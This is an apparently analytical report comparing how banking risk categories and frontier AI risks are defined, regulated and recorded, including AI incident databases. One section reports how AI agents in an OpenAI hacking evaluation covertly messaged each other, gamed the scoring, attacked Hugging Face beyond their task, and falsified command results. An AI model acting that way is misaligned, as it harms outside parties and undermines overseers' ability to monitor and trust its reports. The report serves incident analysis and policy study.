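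Insurers can also refuse to cover the worst cases. In 2017 malware called NotPetya, which Western governments blamed on Russia, spread through the computers of the drug company Merck. Merck claimed about $1.4 billion under its property policies, and insurers argued that the policies excluded acts of war. A New Jersey court rejected the argument because the exclusion concerned armed conflict. In 2022 Lloyd's of London, a market where many insurers do business, told its members to exclude certain state-backed attacks from their cyber policies starting in 2023. The premium therefore reflects little of the risk of the most damaging disasters, because the policy excludes them.

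### Climate-related financial risk

Those who wanted climate risk recognized as a category relied mainly on disclosure. In 2017 a task force set up by the Financial Stability Board, an international group of financial authorities, recommended that companies report how they govern climate risk, how it affects their strategy, how they manage it and which figures they use to track it. The task force, known as the TCFD, divided climate risk into damage from the weather and losses caused by the move away from fossil fuels. The International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB) built the recommendations into a global standard in 2023.

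The SEC's own climate rule, adopted in March 2024, had similar headings. It would also have required some companies to report greenhouse gas emissions and have an outsider check the figures (Venable, *SEC Proposes to Rescind Climate-Related Disclosure Rules*, 2026). On paper the rule had a definition, data, a standard and outside checking, but it never took effect. The SEC suspended it within a month because of lawsuits, stopped defending it in March 2025 and proposed to rescind it on 29 May 2026 (Deloitte, *SEC Proposes Rescission of Climate Disclosure Rule*, 2026). The commission now believes the rule exceeded its legal authority (SBA Office of Advocacy, *SEC’s Recission of Climate-Related Disclosure Rules*). Without the rule, companies would still have to disclose climate risks under the general rules on material information.

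Climate risk was also harder than cyber risk to turn into a list of losses, because banks already recorded those losses in other categories. Damage to a flooded branch is an operational loss, and mortgages that flooded homeowners stop repaying cause credit losses. Most of the concern was about future losses, so supervisors studied climate risk through scenarios. The Bank of England in 2021 and the Federal Reserve in 2023 asked large banks to estimate their losses under hypothetical climate conditions. Neither used the results to set capital. Doing so would have been awkward, because capital rules cover the losses of a single bad year and much of the expected damage is decades away.

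The three US federal banking agencies withdrew their climate principles for large banks in October 2025. Climate risk has done better as a regulated category elsewhere. Australia, for instance, began in 2025 to phase in mandatory climate reporting based on the ISSB standard. Climate losses are no easier to measure there than in the United States, so the difference must come largely from politics and law.

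### Reputational risk

The Basel Committee left reputational risk out of its definition of operational risk, but American supervisors considered reputational risk in their examinations. The Federal Reserve's examination manual defined it as the potential for bad publicity, true or not, to cause a bank to lose customers or revenue or face lawsuits, according to *Federal Reserve Seeks to Codify the Removal of “Reputational Risk”*, a summary by the law firm WBK. Examiners also rated banks on it and told them to correct problems.

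Companies in lawful but unpopular businesses complained that supervisors used these powers to make banks close their accounts, a practice that critics call "debanking". The Federal Reserve dropped reputational risk from its examinations in June 2025, and President Trump attacked its use in an executive order that August. In April 2026 the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) made their own removal of the category binding through a rule effective from 9 June. The rule also bars the two agencies from pressing a bank to drop customers because of their political or religious views (FDIC, 2026). The Federal Reserve proposed a similar rule in *Prohibition on Use of Reputation Risk or Other Supervisory Tools* (2026).

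The two agencies argued that they had never been able to explain how a bank should measure reputational risk, so examiners' personal opinions had influenced their decisions. The OCC also found that its reputation ratings did not help predict which banks would fail once it accounted for examiners' standard ratings of capital, management, earnings and so on. The agencies found the same for formal instructions to banks that mentioned reputation.

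This is better evidence than regulators usually give for or against a category, but it has a serious gap. The OCC said that only its ratings of "fundamental financial risks" improved the prediction, and elsewhere in the rule the agencies give credit, liquidity and interest rate risk as examples of core financial risks. On that reading, the OCC's operational risk ratings failed the same test, but the OCC kept them. The test also counts only bank failures. A category could still be useful if it helps examiners stop mis-selling early, even if mis-selling rarely makes a bank fail.

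Some opponents of the rule pointed to the bank failures of spring 2023, when depositors fled. The agencies replied that those depositors were worried about the banks' finances. The agencies had defined reputational risk to exclude such worries, which makes it very hard for reputational risk to be the main cause of a failure. Other opponents feared that examiners would lose an early warning of predatory practices. The agencies answered that the laws against those practices still applied.

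The agencies restricted only their own conduct, so banks can still manage their reputations as they like. But doing so has become riskier. The OCC later reported that all nine of the largest national banks had denied services over reputation risk. Experts saw political motives in the report and insisted that reputation risk was real, according to Compliance Week's *Banking experts see Trump’s fingerprints on OCC’s ‘debanking’ report* (2026).

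### What made the difference

Being hard to measure did not decide the outcome. In 2001 Goodhart and his colleagues complained, with good reason, about operational risk in much the same way that the agencies later complained about reputational risk. But a bank could at least list its operational losses, such as duplicated payments and lawsuits, and even a bad estimate of the total could start from that list. Cyber losses can be listed too. A damaged reputation shows up only as customers who leave or never come, and nobody can be sure why.

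The legal form of each category also mattered. Operational risk was part of capital rules that American regulators can change only by publishing a proposal and taking comments, and they have still not replaced the models. Reputational risk depended mostly on manuals and guidance, so the Federal Reserve could drop it from examinations with an announcement. Model risk was just as easy to drop, because the agencies had created it through guidance. But a formal rule does not protect a category if opponents can persuade a court or new commissioners that the regulator lacked the authority to make it, as happened with climate disclosure.

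A risk category also lasts longer if people earn a living from it. Operational risk employed managers, modellers and consultants, and SR 11-7 created work for validators. Some of that work has outlived the guidance. The *SR 26-2 / SR 11-7 AI Model Risk Gap Assessment Template* (2026), a worksheet from the consulting firm Data Science & Engineering Experts, still presents SR 11-7 as the foundation of supervision and SR 26-2 as an extension for AI, although the agencies have rescinded SR 11-7 and excluded generative AI from SR 26-2. Security firms and insurers have a similar financial interest in cyber risk. Reputational risk supported few specialists, and the customers who lost their accounts because of it were organized and angry.

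Those customers had political allies, and opponents of climate disclosure saw it as an indirect way to make environmental policy. Operational risk was too dull to attract opponents outside banking. It is hard to say how much weight to give this explanation, because the American retreats on model, climate and reputational risk all came under one administration that wanted lighter regulation in general. The four comparisons also cover only categories well known enough to have a name, so they leave out those that were proposed but never adopted.

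Operational risk may yet lose some of its regulatory standing in the same way. In August 2026 the OCC and the FDIC told examiners to concentrate on material financial risks (Sanneh, 2026, *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*). They also made it harder for examiners to criticize a bank formally, leaving banks to manage more of the smaller risks themselves (Sanneh, 2026, *Safety and soundness rule puts nonmaterial risk onus on banks*). The effect depends largely on how examiners interpret "material". A trader who settles his own trades, as Leeson did, may cost the bank nothing for years, and an examiner who must first show a financial risk could find it hard to object.

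## 2023 to 2026: AI risk acquires definitions, standards and owners

Bankers usually use "AI risk" to mean their own losses from AI tools, which operational risk categories can cover, while AI developers often mean the severe harm that their models might do to outsiders. That harm needed its own definitions, which legislators and companies have been writing since 2023.

### Banks look for somewhere to put AI

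The trade publication Risk.net polls the financial industry every year about its biggest operational risks. In 2025, a handful of respondents wrote in AI. In 2026, AI ranked fifth, with cyber risk still first (*Top 10 op risks 2026*, 2026). AI ranked second among business risks in the insurer Allianz's 2026 survey of companies in all industries (Engineering News, *Cyber risks remain top business risk*, 2026).

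Banks disagree about whether AI is a risk in its own right or something that makes existing risks worse, according to *Top 10 op risks* (2026). The answer affects whether AI can appear in risk rankings. ORX, the association that pools banks' loss data, based its 2026 ranking on the 16 main categories of its classification, which do not include AI. AI therefore could not appear in the top five, which ORX's *Top risk review H1 2026* (2026) lists as information security, third parties, technology, data management and business continuity.

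ORX leaves AI out of its loss categories because it classifies a loss by what happened, and AI is usually part of why it happened. Suppose that in one year fraudsters use a cloned voice to steal €2 million from a bank, the bank's chatbot misquotes interest rates at a cost of €1 million, and an AI tool sends €500,000 to the wrong accounts. In the Basel grid, these are external fraud, a problem with clients and products, and an execution error. If the bank moved all three to a new AI category, its reported fraud losses would fall by €2 million even though fraudsters had stolen just as much.

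A flag avoids this because the bank leaves each loss in its existing category, marks it as involving AI, and can still add up the €3.5 million. ORX has an "AI/ML" (machine learning) flag, and most banks are fitting AI into their existing categories, according to Deloitte's *CTRL + Operational Risk*. ORX is also adding flags for climate, cyber, resilience and third-party risk to its loss data. European regulators did something similar for cyber risk in their new classification, which keeps the seven Basel event types and divides them into 26 narrower ones (ORX's *EBA finalises new operational risk event taxonomy* (2025)).

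Deloitte, which sells advice on AI risk, argues that some AI risks fit none of the ORX categories. Its examples include "hallucination", where a model invents a plausible falsehood, and "prompt injection", where an attacker hides instructions in the text a model reads. The argument is weaker for losses than for hazards. Once an invented answer costs the bank money, the bank can record the loss under clients or execution. Before that, it is a fault in a tool, and perhaps no department sees finding it as its job.

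Ownership is therefore the harder problem. *Op Risk Benchmarking* (2026) introduces Risk.net's 2026 study of 61 banks as a search for "a home for AI risk". The study found that several departments share responsibility for AI risk and that most banks lack enough controls, although four in five already use AI to help manage operational risk. The EU's AI Act was the main influence on banks' AI risk frameworks, even well outside Europe (Risk.net).

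*Lloyds draws a (second) line on AI risk* reports that Lloyds, a British bank, has made its model risk office accountable for the roll-out of AI. Directors therefore know whom to question. But the office belongs to the second line of defence, which normally challenges other people's decisions, and it may find it harder to criticize a system whose introduction it oversaw.

### Do banks that invest in AI lose more?

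McLemore and Mihov (2025), in *AI and Operational Losses*, tested this with the confidential loss reports that large American banks file with the Federal Reserve. Their data covered 259,408 losses of at least $20,000 from 2010 to 2018 at 36 banking groups, which held about 82 per cent of the industry's assets. They measured a bank's investment in AI by the share of its staff whose résumés showed AI skills.

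Mihov and McLemore compared banks in the same quarter, allowing for size, growth, profitability and mix of business. When a bank's share of AI staff was one standard deviation higher, its operational losses relative to its assets were 24 per cent higher. For the median group, with $174 billion of assets, that meant about $12 million in extra losses a quarter. A shorter summary, *Does AI Cause Higher Operational Losses at Banks?* (2025), puts the effect at 4 per cent higher losses for every 10 per cent increase in AI investment.

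The extra losses came from fraud by outsiders, dealings with customers and, less certainly, system failures. Having more AI staff was not significantly associated with losses from fraud by employees, workplace claims or damage to buildings, as one would expect if AI caused the extra losses. It was also not significantly associated with processing errors, where the economists had expected an effect. One standard deviation more AI staff was associated with 22 to 30 per cent more very large losses, depending on the threshold used to define them.

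The economists found no sign that banks hired AI specialists because they were already losing money, since losses did not start rising before the hiring did. In 2010, some banks already employed many science and engineering graduates from universities strong in AI research, which made it easier to recruit AI staff later. The link between AI staffing and losses held when the economists used only the differences in staffing that these ties predicted. This test is valid only if the ties affected losses in no other way. Banks that recruit from such universities may also run more complicated technology. The economists tried to allow for that, but it is hard to separate the two effects with only 36 banks.

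Better detection could explain part of the result, because AI staff may find frauds that other banks never notice. But it is a poor explanation for the very large losses, which any bank would have recorded.

The 24 per cent figure may also be a poor guide to the long run. Losses rose about a year after a bank added AI staff, and the economists found no later effect. That suggests early problems, such as difficulty connecting new software to old systems. If so, a bank that has long employed many AI specialists should not keep losing more than its rivals unless it keeps hiring.

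Banks with stronger risk management suffered less from the effect, but the evidence is thin. The index of risk management covered only 17 of the banks and ended in 2013, so the economists carried its last values forward for five years.

The study's biggest limitation is that its data end in 2018, four years before ChatGPT. At that time, banks needed specialists to build their own models. A bank can now buy a general-purpose model from a developer and use it throughout the business with few specialists. The study also counts only operational losses. McLemore and Mihov cite other research in which AI reduced banks' bad loans, so a bank using AI could lose more through fraud and still be better off overall.

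### Three definitions of harm to outsiders

AI Frontiers' *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* (2025) points out that most techniques for managing risk were developed to protect one person or company. Legislators instead had to define an AI developer's risk by what happens to other people.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 defines "systemic risk" as a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models. In banking, the same term refers to the danger that one failure spreads through the financial system. Under the Act, the risk must be able to spread widely and must have a significant effect on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act sets no minimum number of victims. It presumes that a model is among the most capable if its training took more than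 10²⁵ calculations.

Developers can sign a Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Signatories must always assess four systemic risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. They must also look for others.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines "catastrophic risk" as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.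 The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the European figure, and puts its heaviest duties on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million.

New York's RAISE Act originally used the term "critical harm", with a threshold of 100 people harmed or $1 billion in damage (Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025)). Lawmakers later replaced this with California's definition (Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026)). The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so in December 2026 only the European and Californian definitions are in force. An Illinois law also takes effect in 2027 (Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026)).

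California also changed its threshold. An earlier version of the bill, which a California Assembly committee analysed, set it at more than 100 people. Nobody had a record of past AI disasters from which to derive either figure, just as the Basel Committee had no loss record behind its 20 per cent. From January 2027 a state department must advise every year on whether to update the law's definitions (California Legislature), whereas the Basel definition has stayed the same for more than twenty years.

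Developers also have their own definitions. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI defined "severe harm" as either the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A cyberattack that destroyed $5 billion of property could be catastrophic under Californian law but fall far short of severe harm under OpenAI's policy.

| | EU: systemic risk | California and New York: catastrophic risk | OpenAI, April 2025: severe harm |
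|---|---|---|---|
| Size of harm | No number | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of property damage | Thousands killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars |
| Probability | No number | "Foreseeable and material" | No number |
| Main hazards | Weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattack, manipulation | Weapons of mass destruction, unsupervised cyberattack or crime, evading control | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, AI that improves itself |

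Bank supervisors set a probability of one year in a thousand and required the size of the loss to be calculated from it. The American states instead set the size of the harm and described its probability only as "foreseeable and material", so one developer might treat a chance of one in a hundred as material and another might ignore it.

### What the definitions leave out

The Basel Committee excluded reputational risk from operational risk by name. Most of the gaps in the AI definitions are less obvious.

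One gap is that California's law counts only harm from a single incident. If criminals used a model to commit 20,000 separate thefts of $100,000 each, the victims would lose $2 billion, but no single theft would come near the threshold. Another gap is cyberattacks under human supervision. The law can cover a model that attacks a hospital's computers on its own, but not one that does so under a hacker's close direction, unless the model also evades somebody's control or helps with a weapon. The European code covers cyberattacks without this condition.

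The Californian definition also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, and information that people could get in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. A developer therefore isn't responsible for a model that repeats a chemistry textbook, but the exclusion doesn't cover information available only from a competitor's model.

Whether a list of AI risks includes manipulation depends on who writes it. The European code includes it. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from the risks it tracks. California's list doesn't mention manipulation, although a model acting without supervision that deceived people out of their money could count as committing theft.

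The American definitions also mostly exclude discrimination and consumer deception. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* notes that most other state AI laws deal with those problems, so leaving them out is reasonable, much as supervisors left loan fraud under credit risk. No comparable set of laws covers harm that builds up slowly across millions of users. Neither American law would count it, and the European Act would do so only if someone showed that it came specifically from the capabilities of the most advanced models.

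### A banking regulator takes on AI developers

New York put its Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, in charge of overseeing frontier AI. The department's acting head presented this as an extension of its existing work (GRC Report, *New York Moves to Rein In Frontier AI*). Large developers will pay for the new office through assessments, according to BillTrack50. The office got its first full-time employee in September 2026 (Spangler 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*) and opened registration for developers in November. A week later, the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act (EconoTimes 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*). *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan 2026) proposes that states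 exchange developers' confidential safety reports through a platform that financial regulators already use.

New York relaxed its rules on who should own the risk inside a company. The original act required developers to designate senior compliance staff. The amended act requires them to publish a framework describing their internal governance, thresholds for dangerous capabilities, safeguards and use of outside evaluators. The amending bill, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), requires a description "in detail" of how the developer handles each subject, while California requires a description of how the developer "approaches" it. In both states, the developer chooses its own thresholds. It must comply with the framework it writes, which gives it a reason not to promise much.

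The penalties are small relative to the developers' revenue. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, and New York up to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company with $500 million of revenue, the smallest that these duties cover, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue. These maximum fines are the same for every developer, whereas a bank's capital charge grows with the bank.

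### Who writes the standards

Both states tell developers to describe how they use national and international standards and industry best practice, but neither names any. Four bodies are the main candidates to supply them.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 and a supplement on generative AI in July 2024. The framework is voluntary and divides the work into governing, mapping, measuring and managing risk. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, diversity and climate change, so a change of administration can alter the scope of even a voluntary framework.

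ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, sets requirements for an organization's AI management system, including policies, assigned roles, risk assessments and internal audits. Outside firms can certify that an organization meets it. Certification shows customers that the organization has a process for managing AI, but not how dangerous its models are. The standard applies to any organization that makes or uses AI, so a bank and a frontier developer can hold the same certificate.

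A joint committee of Europe's standards organizations, CEN and CENELEC, is writing standards for the AI Act, starting with "high-risk" uses such as hiring and credit scoring. The European Commission originally wanted the standards by April 2025, but the committee missed that date and released its first draft, on quality management, for public comment that October. In the meantime, developers of the most capable models rely on the Code of Practice.

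The fourth body, the Frontier Model Forum, belongs to the developers. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. It publishes reports on how its members test models and set thresholds. Like the trade associations whose survey gave the Basel Committee its definition of operational risk, it knows the subject better than the regulators do and has an interest in standards that its members already meet. The state laws make its reports more influential by referring to "industry-consensus best practices", because its members largely form that consensus.

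### The Campos proposal

Developers could instead borrow from older industries. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) compared the safety policies that companies had published by 2024 with ordinary risk management, and found that the policies generally ignored it. The companies had not said how much risk they would accept or estimated the risk in numbers, and they had no systematic way of finding new risks. Most of the team worked at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates developers' policies.

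Their proposal starts with a risk tolerance, a level of risk that the developer commits not to exceed. Ideally this would combine probability and severity. Until that is possible, it could limit the probability of a described event, for example by allowing at most a 10 per cent chance each year that a model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. That figure was only an illustration, and it is lax, because over ten years it allows a 65 per cent chance of at least one such event. American aviation rules, which the team cites as an example to follow, allow less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

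The developer then turns the tolerance into two indicators it can measure. A key risk indicator, which banks also use, might be the model's score on a set of hacking tasks. A key control indicator measures how well the safeguards work, for example the share of harmful requests they stop. When the risk indicator crosses a threshold, the control indicator has to reach a threshold of its own.

Suppose the tolerance is a 1 per cent chance per year of a serious attack on a power grid, and the risk falls in proportion to the share of attempts that the safeguards block. If experts think a model with a certain score would create a 5 per cent chance without safeguards, the safeguards must block 80 per cent of attempts. If the next model would create a 20 per cent chance, they must block 95 per cent. A developer whose best safeguards block 90 per cent would be left with a 2 per cent chance with that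 model, and under the proposal it would have to stop development until its safeguards improved.

The developer can do most of this work before the final training run. It can set the tolerance, choose the tasks and predict which safeguards it will need, so that only the testing is left when the model is ready. Campos and colleagues also want a named owner for each risk, a board that oversees senior managers' decisions, and an independent audit function that can challenge them. This is close to the three lines of defence in banks. The European code similarly separates responsibility for overseeing, managing, monitoring and checking systemic risk.

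The weak point is the link between the test score and the probability. Campos and colleagues would ask experts, for example, which hacking tasks a model would have to complete to raise a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large American company by 10 percentage points. Banks did something similar in their scenario workshops, where changing a manager's guess could double the capital requirement. But a bank could at least look at its own smaller frauds before making estimates about a large one.

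The proposal would still improve on a policy with no stated tolerance, because an outsider can dispute a figure of 5 per cent and ask which experts supplied it. Campos and colleagues think regulators should set the tolerance through a democratic process, as aviation regulators do. Until that happens, a developer would set its own tolerance, estimate its own risk and decide whether the estimate exceeds the tolerance. Bank supervisors never gave banks that much freedom, and the Basel Committee still abolished the banks' models.

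## AI incident records and attempts to put numbers on AI risk

Campos and colleagues propose that AI developers compare their risk with a tolerance. To do this, a developer needs to know what has gone wrong and how often. Banks got this information from their own staff, who recorded duplicate payments and card frauds, whereas most records of AI incidents come from news stories.

### Who keeps the records

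The AI Incident Database is a public collection of press reports that readers submit and editors sort. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) gives the database's definition of an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event to people, property ..." involving an AI system. Because the harm can be alleged, editors can add a lawsuit before a court has ruled on it.

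The database's numbering had reached 1,618 by the end of July 2026, with 148 incidents added in the previous three months. The largest groups were scams and impersonations, with 27 incidents, and political manipulation, with 25 (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*). Atherton warned that the sizes of these groups do not show how often each kind of harm happens. For example, many of the political entries came from Kosovo because Atherton had gone back through local coverage of its elections.

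The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a much larger monitor with very little human work. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service scans more than 150,000 articles a day. Language models then pick out the incidents and fill in details such as the type of harm, its severity and the country. They also pick out "hazards", events that could plausibly lead to harm. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* page listed a total of about 19,565 in early December 2026.

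Some of the monitor's hazards are near misses, such as a cyberattack on two Greek ministries that security staff stopped. Others are opinions, such as Elon Musk's warning that AI might wipe out humanity, which is listed with "physical (death)" as the type of harm. A news story that appears more than four days after an event is likely to become a separate entry.

In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) combined the two databases with a third public collection, merged duplicates and dropped OECD entries in which nobody had been harmed. This left 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026.

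Even the larger totals probably miss a lot of harm, because most AI errors never become news stories, so they are a reasonable lower bound but a poor guide to trends. Booth (2026), a reporter at TIME, found that the AI Incident Database's count rose by 50 per cent a year from 2022 to 2024. Harm may have risen that fast, or the count may have risen simply because people used AI more and journalists wrote about it more.

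Two laws require companies to report incidents themselves, and *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) sets out what each covers. The EU's AI Act requires reports of "serious incidents", meaning a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. Providers of high-risk systems have two days to report an infrastructure disruption, ten days to report a death and 15 days to report the rest. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), the Act also requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents.

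California's law covers fewer events. It defines a "critical safety incident" as any of four events: someone steals or tampers with a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), causing death or injury; a developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury; a catastrophic risk materializes; or a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Only deception can be reportable before anyone is hurt, and it doesn't count if it happened in a test designed to provoke it. New York has adopted the same definition.

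| Record | Who reports | What counts | What the public can see | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Readers and editors, from the press | Alleged harm or near harm | Every entry | 1,618 by the end of July 2026 |
| OECD monitor | Software, from the press | Harm, or a plausible threat of it | Every entry | About 19,565 in early December 2026 |
| EU AI Act | Providers | Serious harm that has happened | No individual reports | No published total |
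| California's SB 53 | Developers and members of the public | Four kinds of critical safety incident | An anonymized yearly summary | No published total |

The first Californian summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The reports it will summarize are exempt from the state's public records law.

### An AI incident next to a bank loss

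These records contain less than a bank's entry for a single duplicate payment:

| Field in a bank's loss record | Nearest equivalent in AI incident records |
|---|---|
| Dates of occurrence, discovery and accounting | Usually one date, which may be the date of the news story |
| Business line | Industry, in the OECD monitor |
| Event type, from a list of seven | Several competing lists |
| Gross loss | No standard field |
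| Recovery | No standard field |
| Cause | A written description, sometimes with a label |

California's form is the shortest. According to Counsel Stack's copy of the law, the developer gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, and a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and says whether it was using the model internally.

Without loss amounts, every entry has the same weight. The 148 new incidents in the AI Incident Database include a name-reading system that skipped graduates at a college ceremony in Arizona and a suicide that followed conversations with a chatbot. Some titles mention a sum, such as a $13,000 extortion with a cloned voice, but most do not. Money would be a poor measure of many of these harms. Transport accident investigators count deaths and injuries, and AI databases could do the same.

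The AI Incident Database has several classification schemes, but nobody has applied any of them to all its entries. Sidhu and colleagues don't think this is necessarily a fault, since some schemes describe why a system failed and others describe the harm it caused. But banks shared the Basel grid, so supervisors could add up losses across banks.

Incident counts also need a denominator. If reported chatbot harms double in a year while chatbot use triples, reported harms per conversation fall by a third, but a reader of the database sees only the doubling. Bank supervisors could divide losses by a bank's income, but nobody publishes comparable figures for how much people use each AI system, and for what.

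The largest difference is in who reports the incidents. Banks reported their own losses, however incompletely. Allmendinger and colleagues matched 1,901 AI incidents to SEC filings and found that the companies had themselves reported fewer than 2 per cent of them. In half of the incidents, the company had not warned investors about that type of risk, either before the incident or in its next filing.

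Companies disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67 per cent of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but for only 2 per cent of harms to society at large. The study's example of a societal harm is a change to Google's search engine that cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60 to 80 per cent. The gap is roughly what one would expect, since securities law requires companies to disclose what matters to investors. Language models did most of the sorting, but they agreed closely with a human coder on a sample of 100 incidents.

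### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack software when some of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI and a team of outside investigators each published findings on 26 August, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. The outside team had two people from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, a safety research group. They spent six days at OpenAI and read or analysed about 1,300 logs.

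METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how AI agents (copies of a model working on their own) communicated with one another although OpenAI meant to keep them apart. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and many had an impossible task because 30 to 40 per cent of the programs in the test could not be broken into in the required way. While looking for a way to cheat, some agents found that they could leave messages for one another in a shared internal system. About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files this way in less than a week.

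Within four hours the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answers without doing the tasks, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a summary by Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators. They did not simply submit those answers, because they assumed in their written reasoning that the scoring program would read their logs and fail them. As METR understood it, OpenAI had not set up any such check.

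About 700 agents then joined the attack on Hugging Face and gained the ability to run code on its servers. METR concluded that they were looking mainly for clues about how the scoring worked, and less for solutions to steal. Agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but more than 90 per cent of those already active on the message board joined it. In about 7 per cent of the logs, agents had falsified the results of some commands. The cases METR found were small trials, but it could not rule out better-hidden cases.

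METR could establish less about why the agents did this. OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered, and the two sides agreed on seven questions, which left out how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. Agents had used similar message boards since May, and their intrusion into OpenAI's own systems continued after 13 July, but both were out of scope. About 95 per cent of the attackers were copies of an unreleased model that METR could not question. METR also needed AI to read most of the logs, and used a model that made up the other 5 per cent of the attackers. METR found that this model tended to describe the agents too charitably.

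OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. In comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on the forum LessWrong, readers objected that an investigation on these terms was not independent. One wanted AI companies to give investigators the same access that the US National Transportation Safety Board gets. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free computing, and admitted that it had worried about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in. But OpenAI invited the team back twice when its data proved incomplete, and METR stands by its conclusions. The investigation depended on OpenAI's cooperation, much as bank supervisors had learned of Daiwa's losses only when the bank chose to tell them.

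A standard incident record would keep very little of this beyond a date, a short description and probably a cyberattack label. In the Basel grid, the break-in is external fraud for Hugging Face, but OpenAI's loss would be little more than the cost of cleaning up. The messages in May, the attack on Hugging Face and the intrusion into OpenAI's systems could be counted as one incident or three.

It is also uncertain whether California's law covers the break-in. No deaths or injuries were reported, so only the clause on deception could apply. The agents falsified logs, and the test was designed to measure hacking, not deception. But Greenblatt reports that they rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people, since their target was the scoring program. OpenAI could argue that fooling a scoring program does not show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A regulator could answer that the same techniques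 would work against any monitoring that relies on logs.

### Is this AI's Barings?

In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators called the attack "a major warning shot" and thought it might be the last. METR was using the attack to argue for new routines even before its report came out, much as consultants had used Barings. It wanted companies to log such incidents systematically and independent researchers to investigate the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR had already documented dozens of other incidents at the major AI companies.

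Both cases also had early warnings. Barings' auditors had warned the bank, and OpenAI's agents had been using unauthorized message boards for about two months before the attack.

But Barings collapsed and its shareholders lost everything, while OpenAI carried on after the Hugging Face attack. Bankers could see at once that the same thing might happen to them, and a missing check on a trader was easy to explain and fix. The official inquiry into Barings did not need the bank's permission to publish. When Barings failed, operational risk was still a vague term, whereas California and the EU had both written loss of control into their rules before the Hugging Face attack. The attack is therefore more likely to test the AI definitions than to create them.

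How people label the break-in could still affect who takes the blame. If they call it a security failure, the staff who ran the internal systems have to explain it. If they call it a badly designed test, the blame falls on whoever set impossible tasks. If they call it a loss of control, the people who trained the model have to answer for it. METR's terms excluded the evidence on training. Less than five months after the attack, it is too early to know which label will last.

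### Thresholds and words in place of probabilities

Developers mostly avoid estimating how likely a disaster is. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes how they instead set thresholds for what a model can do, decide which safeguards each threshold requires, and test the model. For example, a developer might decide that a model able to guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen needs much stronger protection against theft.

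A company can test a model's abilities against a threshold in days, without estimating how many terrorists there are. The Basel Committee's first capital rules also set requirements without measuring risk. But a board can't tell from a threshold how much risk remains once the safeguards are in place, which is the main objection in Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*.

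Companies also rate AI risk in words. The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from 2023, graded dangers as low, medium, high or critical according to what a model could do. Other ratings of "low" risk are judgements about the chance of harm, and these are hard to interpret without a number. Suppose five developers each rate their yearly risk of a catastrophe as low for ten years. "Low" could reasonably mean one in 10,000 or one in 100. The chance of at least one catastrophe in that time would be about 0.5 per cent in the first case and about 39 per cent in the second.

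### A model of ransomware attacks

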